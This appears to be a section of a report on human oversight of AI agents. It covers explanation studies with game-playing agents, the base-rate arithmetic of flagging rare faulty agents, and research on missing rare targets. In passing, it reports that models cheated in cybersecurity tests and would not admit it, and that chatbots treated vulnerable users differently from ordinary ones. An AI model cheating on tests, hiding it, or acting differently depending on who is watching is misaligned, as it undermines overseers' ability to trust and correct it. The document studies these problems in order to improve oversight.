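A game screen also shows the overseer most of what matters. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) gives a fuller account of the strategy-game experiment with 124 people. The agent was a tank surrounded by four objects, and at each of 14 decisions it had to attack one of them. Participants predicted which one and gave their reasons. In every group, at least half of the participants reasoned from what they could see on the map. The researchers conclude that the visible situation is itself part of the explanation. Someone overseeing a coding agent has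 less of this evidence, because the agent may be changing files that aren't on the screen.

An added explanation can draw attention away from the situation. People who saw only the reward bars cited the map significantly less often than the other groups did, perhaps partly because the bars were some distance from the map on the screen. It is unclear whether the bars helped them predict the agent's moves.

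The researchers built their own game because people watching commercial strategy games can become so engrossed that they miss the decisions under study. Commercial games also allow far more choices, with about 10²⁶ possible actions in StarCraft II. Even with only four choices in the researchers' game, the fullest explanation of one decision had 24 reward bars, each with five saliency maps. At the same rate, explaining one decision by an agent with 100 choices would take 600 bars and 3,000 maps.

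The rules took 20 minutes to teach, although 97 of the 124 participants had already played similar games for at least 10 hours. In the two groups without reward bars, people with gaming or engineering backgrounds tended to describe the agent better. If experience helps in such a simple game, it probably matters more to someone reviewing an agent's changes to unfamiliar software.

### Time to decide, and what a replay can prevent

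People can still run out of time with a complicated explanation when they have minutes to decide. Participants in the strategy game had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the others, far more than the test driver in Tempe had. Anderson and colleagues counted 17 occasions when people with both kinds of explanation ran out of time, compared with 10 in the other three groups combined. At every decision, having both explanations added more time than the sum of what each added on its own.

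Speed can also make a game harder to oversee than a deployed system. A video of Ms. Pacman keeps moving while the viewer tries to read a heat map, but a coding agent can wait indefinitely for someone to approve a command. Findings from full-speed play may therefore underestimate how well a careful code reviewer could use the same information.

Olson and colleagues designed their altered screens for people reviewing a recording of the agent. A reviewer would stop at an important frame and ask for screens on which the agent would act differently. This works well for deciding whether to accept an agent, because nothing happens while the reviewer is thinking. Developers can do something similar by rerunning a coding agent in a copy of its working environment, but they can't easily return a website to its earlier state or reproduce another person's reply.

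An overseer can spot a failure in a replay, but can prevent one only while a safe action is still available. The person overseeing Pong always had a safe action, but in CoinRun it was sometimes too late. Deployments include both situations. A user can reject a command to delete a database until it runs, but someone overseeing a moving car must act early enough for it to stop.

### Predicting an agent that plays unlike a person

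On 4 of the 14 decisions in the strategy game, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. In two of those four, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones. On one of these two, everyone who saw only the reward bars answered wrong.

In the other two decisions, the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere although a tank was threatening one of its allies. At least 77% of participants predicted one of these decisions wrongly. Many expected the agent to protect its ally, and one participant wrote that it was "rogue and insane". But Anderson and colleagues found that the agent ignored enemy tanks unless a tank was the only enemy left. This is probably because none of its six types of reward was for damaging tanks.

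People predicted the agent's moves much better when it did what a person would do. In four other decisions, at least 75% of those who saw no explanations were right. In one of these, the agent had only one enemy to attack, and nearly everyone predicted the move. Gyevnar and Towers list such easy guesses as a weakness of prediction tests. An average over all 14 decisions would depend mainly on how many easy and difficult ones the researchers included.

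Participants predicted each move before they saw its explanation, so the test measured what they had learned from earlier explanations. An overseer needs similar knowledge to anticipate a problem, but doesn't have to predict every move. Someone who can't tell which fort the agent will attack may still know that it avoids attacking its allies.

It is unclear how far this difficulty carries over to language models. They learn from human writing, so many of their steps should look more familiar than those of an agent that learned only from points. That familiarity could also mislead an overseer into assuming that a model acts for the reasons a person would.

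### Silent networks and agents that respond to being watched

The Space Invaders agent can't answer questions, so its overseer has less evidence than someone overseeing a language model, but also can't be misled by the agent's own account of itself. Its network produces numbers for the possible moves, and researchers have to use those numbers or its behaviour to explain what it does, or to tell whether it can see its ship. A person who oversees a language model can ask what it is doing and may get a useful answer, but most of the leading models that cheated in the UK's cybersecurity tests would not admit it.

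The game agents also had no apparent knowledge of the person judging them. Even the Road Runner agent got past its Blocker only by chance. As far as anyone knows, these agents play the same way whether or not a person is watching, so recorded games are a fair sample of their behaviour in similar situations.

This assumption fails when an agent can tell who it is dealing with, as the chatbots trained on simulated users could. Reading any number of conversations with ordinary users would not have shown an overseer how those chatbots treated vulnerable users.

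### When most of the agents are sound

In the strategy game, participants had to notice a flaw that the researchers had neither planted nor told them about. During training, the agent made random moves, some of which hit its allies, and it learned to predict the penalties for those hits. It still predicted them after training, when it no longer moved at random. The researchers asked about misbehaviour at every decision. But when participants described the agent's method at the end, only 8 of the 124 mentioned this flaw, and all 8 had seen the reward bars.

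Eight of the 124 people mentioned the flaw, a much smaller share than the 27 of 30 who found the faulty Space Invaders agent when they knew there was one. Others may have noticed the flaw without mentioning it, and it hardly showed in the agent's play.

Participants who are told that one of two agents is faulty also face a base rate (the share of agents that are faulty) of 50%, which is likely far higher than in practice. The table shows the results for 1,000 agents at two base rates, assuming an overseer catches 90% of faulty agents and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones.

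| | Half are faulty | 1 in 100 is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty agents flagged | 450 of 500 | 9 of 10 |
| Sound agents flagged | 50 of 500 | 99 of 990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 8% |

The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = cb / [cb + w(1 − b)]

Here c is the share of faulty agents the overseer catches, w is the share of sound agents they wrongly flag, and b is the base rate of faults. The overseer is equally skilled in both columns, but when faults are rare, even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct flags because there are so many sound agents.

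The flags are still useful at the lower base rate. A second reviewer could examine the 108 flagged agents instead of all 1,000 and would miss only the one faulty agent that the first overseer passed. But 11 out of every 12 flags would be false, and people may start to ignore them. For half of the flags to be right, the overseer could wrongly flag only about 0.9% of sound agents instead of 10%.

Asking people to choose between two agents does not measure how often they would miss a faulty agent or wrongly flag a sound one. In Space Invaders, 90% of participants chose correctly, but they all judged the same pair, so the figure is not the share of faulty agents that one person would catch. Participants also had no way to say that both agents were sound, so anyone who missed the faulty agent also had to flag the sound one.

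In signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgements, an overseer gives each agent a level of suspicion, which varies but tends to be higher for faulty agents. When choosing from a pair, the overseer picks the agent that seems more suspicious. When judging a single agent, the overseer must also decide how much suspicion is enough for a flag, and a choice between two agents doesn't show where that threshold would be.

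If suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for sound and faulty agents, someone who picks out the faulty agent in 90% of sound-faulty pairs could catch 82% of faulty agents while wrongly flagging 18% of sound ones. With a stricter threshold, they would wrongly flag only 1% of sound agents but catch just 30% of faulty ones. If 1 agent in 100 were faulty, about 4% of flagged agents would be faulty with the first threshold and 23% with the second. The Space Invaders result can't show which threshold people would use.

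### How often people miss rare targets

People tend to need stronger evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. In each comparison, about half of the pictures contained a target in one condition, and fewer did in the other, usually 2% to 5%. People were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not measurably change.

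The average may be too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. But the shifts were consistently in the same direction, and individual experiments have found that making targets rare can raise the share people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%.

In the base-rate example, the same change could raise the share of faulty agents the overseer missed from 10% to 40%. If their ability stayed the same, signal detection theory predicts that they would wrongly flag about 1% of sound agents. At a base rate of 1 in 100, they would flag 6 faulty agents and about 10 sound ones out of 1,000. About 37% of their flags would be right, instead of 8%, but they would miss 4 faulty agents instead of 1.

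Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with breast cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases together. Radiologists missed a much higher share of these cancers in normal work than in the later session.

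People who know that targets exist may still miss the rare kinds. In the phone game Airport Scanner, players search luggage for 78 illegal items. They found items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases, but those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time in only 27%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The underlying study, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, used millions of searches. An overseer who expects some agents to be faulty could similarly miss a fault that almost never occurs.

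People may miss rare targets partly because they stop concentrating. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 screens for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared on 10% of the screens for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the screens, participants said whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the 10% group. The study did not control when people's minds wandered, so it is weaker evidence that mind wandering caused the misses than an experiment that did.

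Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where people learned after every picture whether they were right (p = 0.034), probably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. A programmer who approves one harmless command after another gets similar confirmation. The rarity of dangerous commands from a coding agent may therefore be one reason, along with fatigue, that testers approved most of them.

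*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and notes that it also affects airport screeners and drivers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempted remedies, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. The only one that increased detection was inserting short periods with many targets and feedback into longer periods with few targets and no feedback. It also increased false alarms, as a more lenient threshold would.

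### Real users, simplified tasks and tests without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three ways to test an explanation. Researchers can test it with real users doing a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. They can test it with people doing a simplified version of that task. Or they can test it without people, using a proxy for usefulness such as how few features the explanation contains. These categories also suit other oversight experiments.

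| Way of testing | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real users, real tasks | Radiologists reading mammograms; teams auditing a language model with a planted objective; testers approving a coding agent's commands |
| People, simplified tasks | Choosing between Atari clips; blocking moves in Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner; finding the hint-reading agent in Breakout and the faulty one in Space Invaders; comparing Ms. Pacman agents and identifying their goals; predicting the strategy-game agent |
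| No people | A program blocking moves in Catcher; edited versions of Breakout and Amidar; Pong with a lazy opponent; the planned benchmark for repairing agents |

Some cases are borderline. The coding testers were not working on their own projects, but Doshi-Velez and Kim count a shortened or partial task as real if the participants are experts in the field. The people who chose between Atari clips were really training an agent, so their task counts as simplified only when it stands in for work that has no score. The Tempe driver was a real user doing a real task, but a single crash can't show how often such drivers fail.

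Tests with real users provide the strongest evidence because they directly measure whether an explanation works as intended, but they are expensive and hard to control. With simplified tasks, researchers can recruit more people for less money and change one condition at a time, such as the time limit for decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider tests without people most suitable once experiments with people have shown that the chosen measure is a good substitute, or when a method is too immature to try on people.

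The research on rare targets is probably the best argument for simplified tasks. Radiologists had long suspected that rarity affects their judgements, but early experiments with medical images gave mixed results. Psychologists then found a large effect in simple searches, and Evans and colleagues later found one in a working clinic. The simple tasks may have exaggerated the effect, because many gave constant feedback that radiologists don't get, but experts in the clinic also missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare.

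That prediction was possible because the simple searches preserved rarity, the feature that mattered. Faults were not rare in the Space Invaders experiment, where one of the two agents was faulty. A new version could show each participant 50 agents one at a time, with only one unable to see its ship. Each person would judge only one faulty agent, so researchers would need about 35 people to estimate a catch rate of around 90% to within 10 percentage points. At five minutes per agent, participants would spend a total of about 146 hours.
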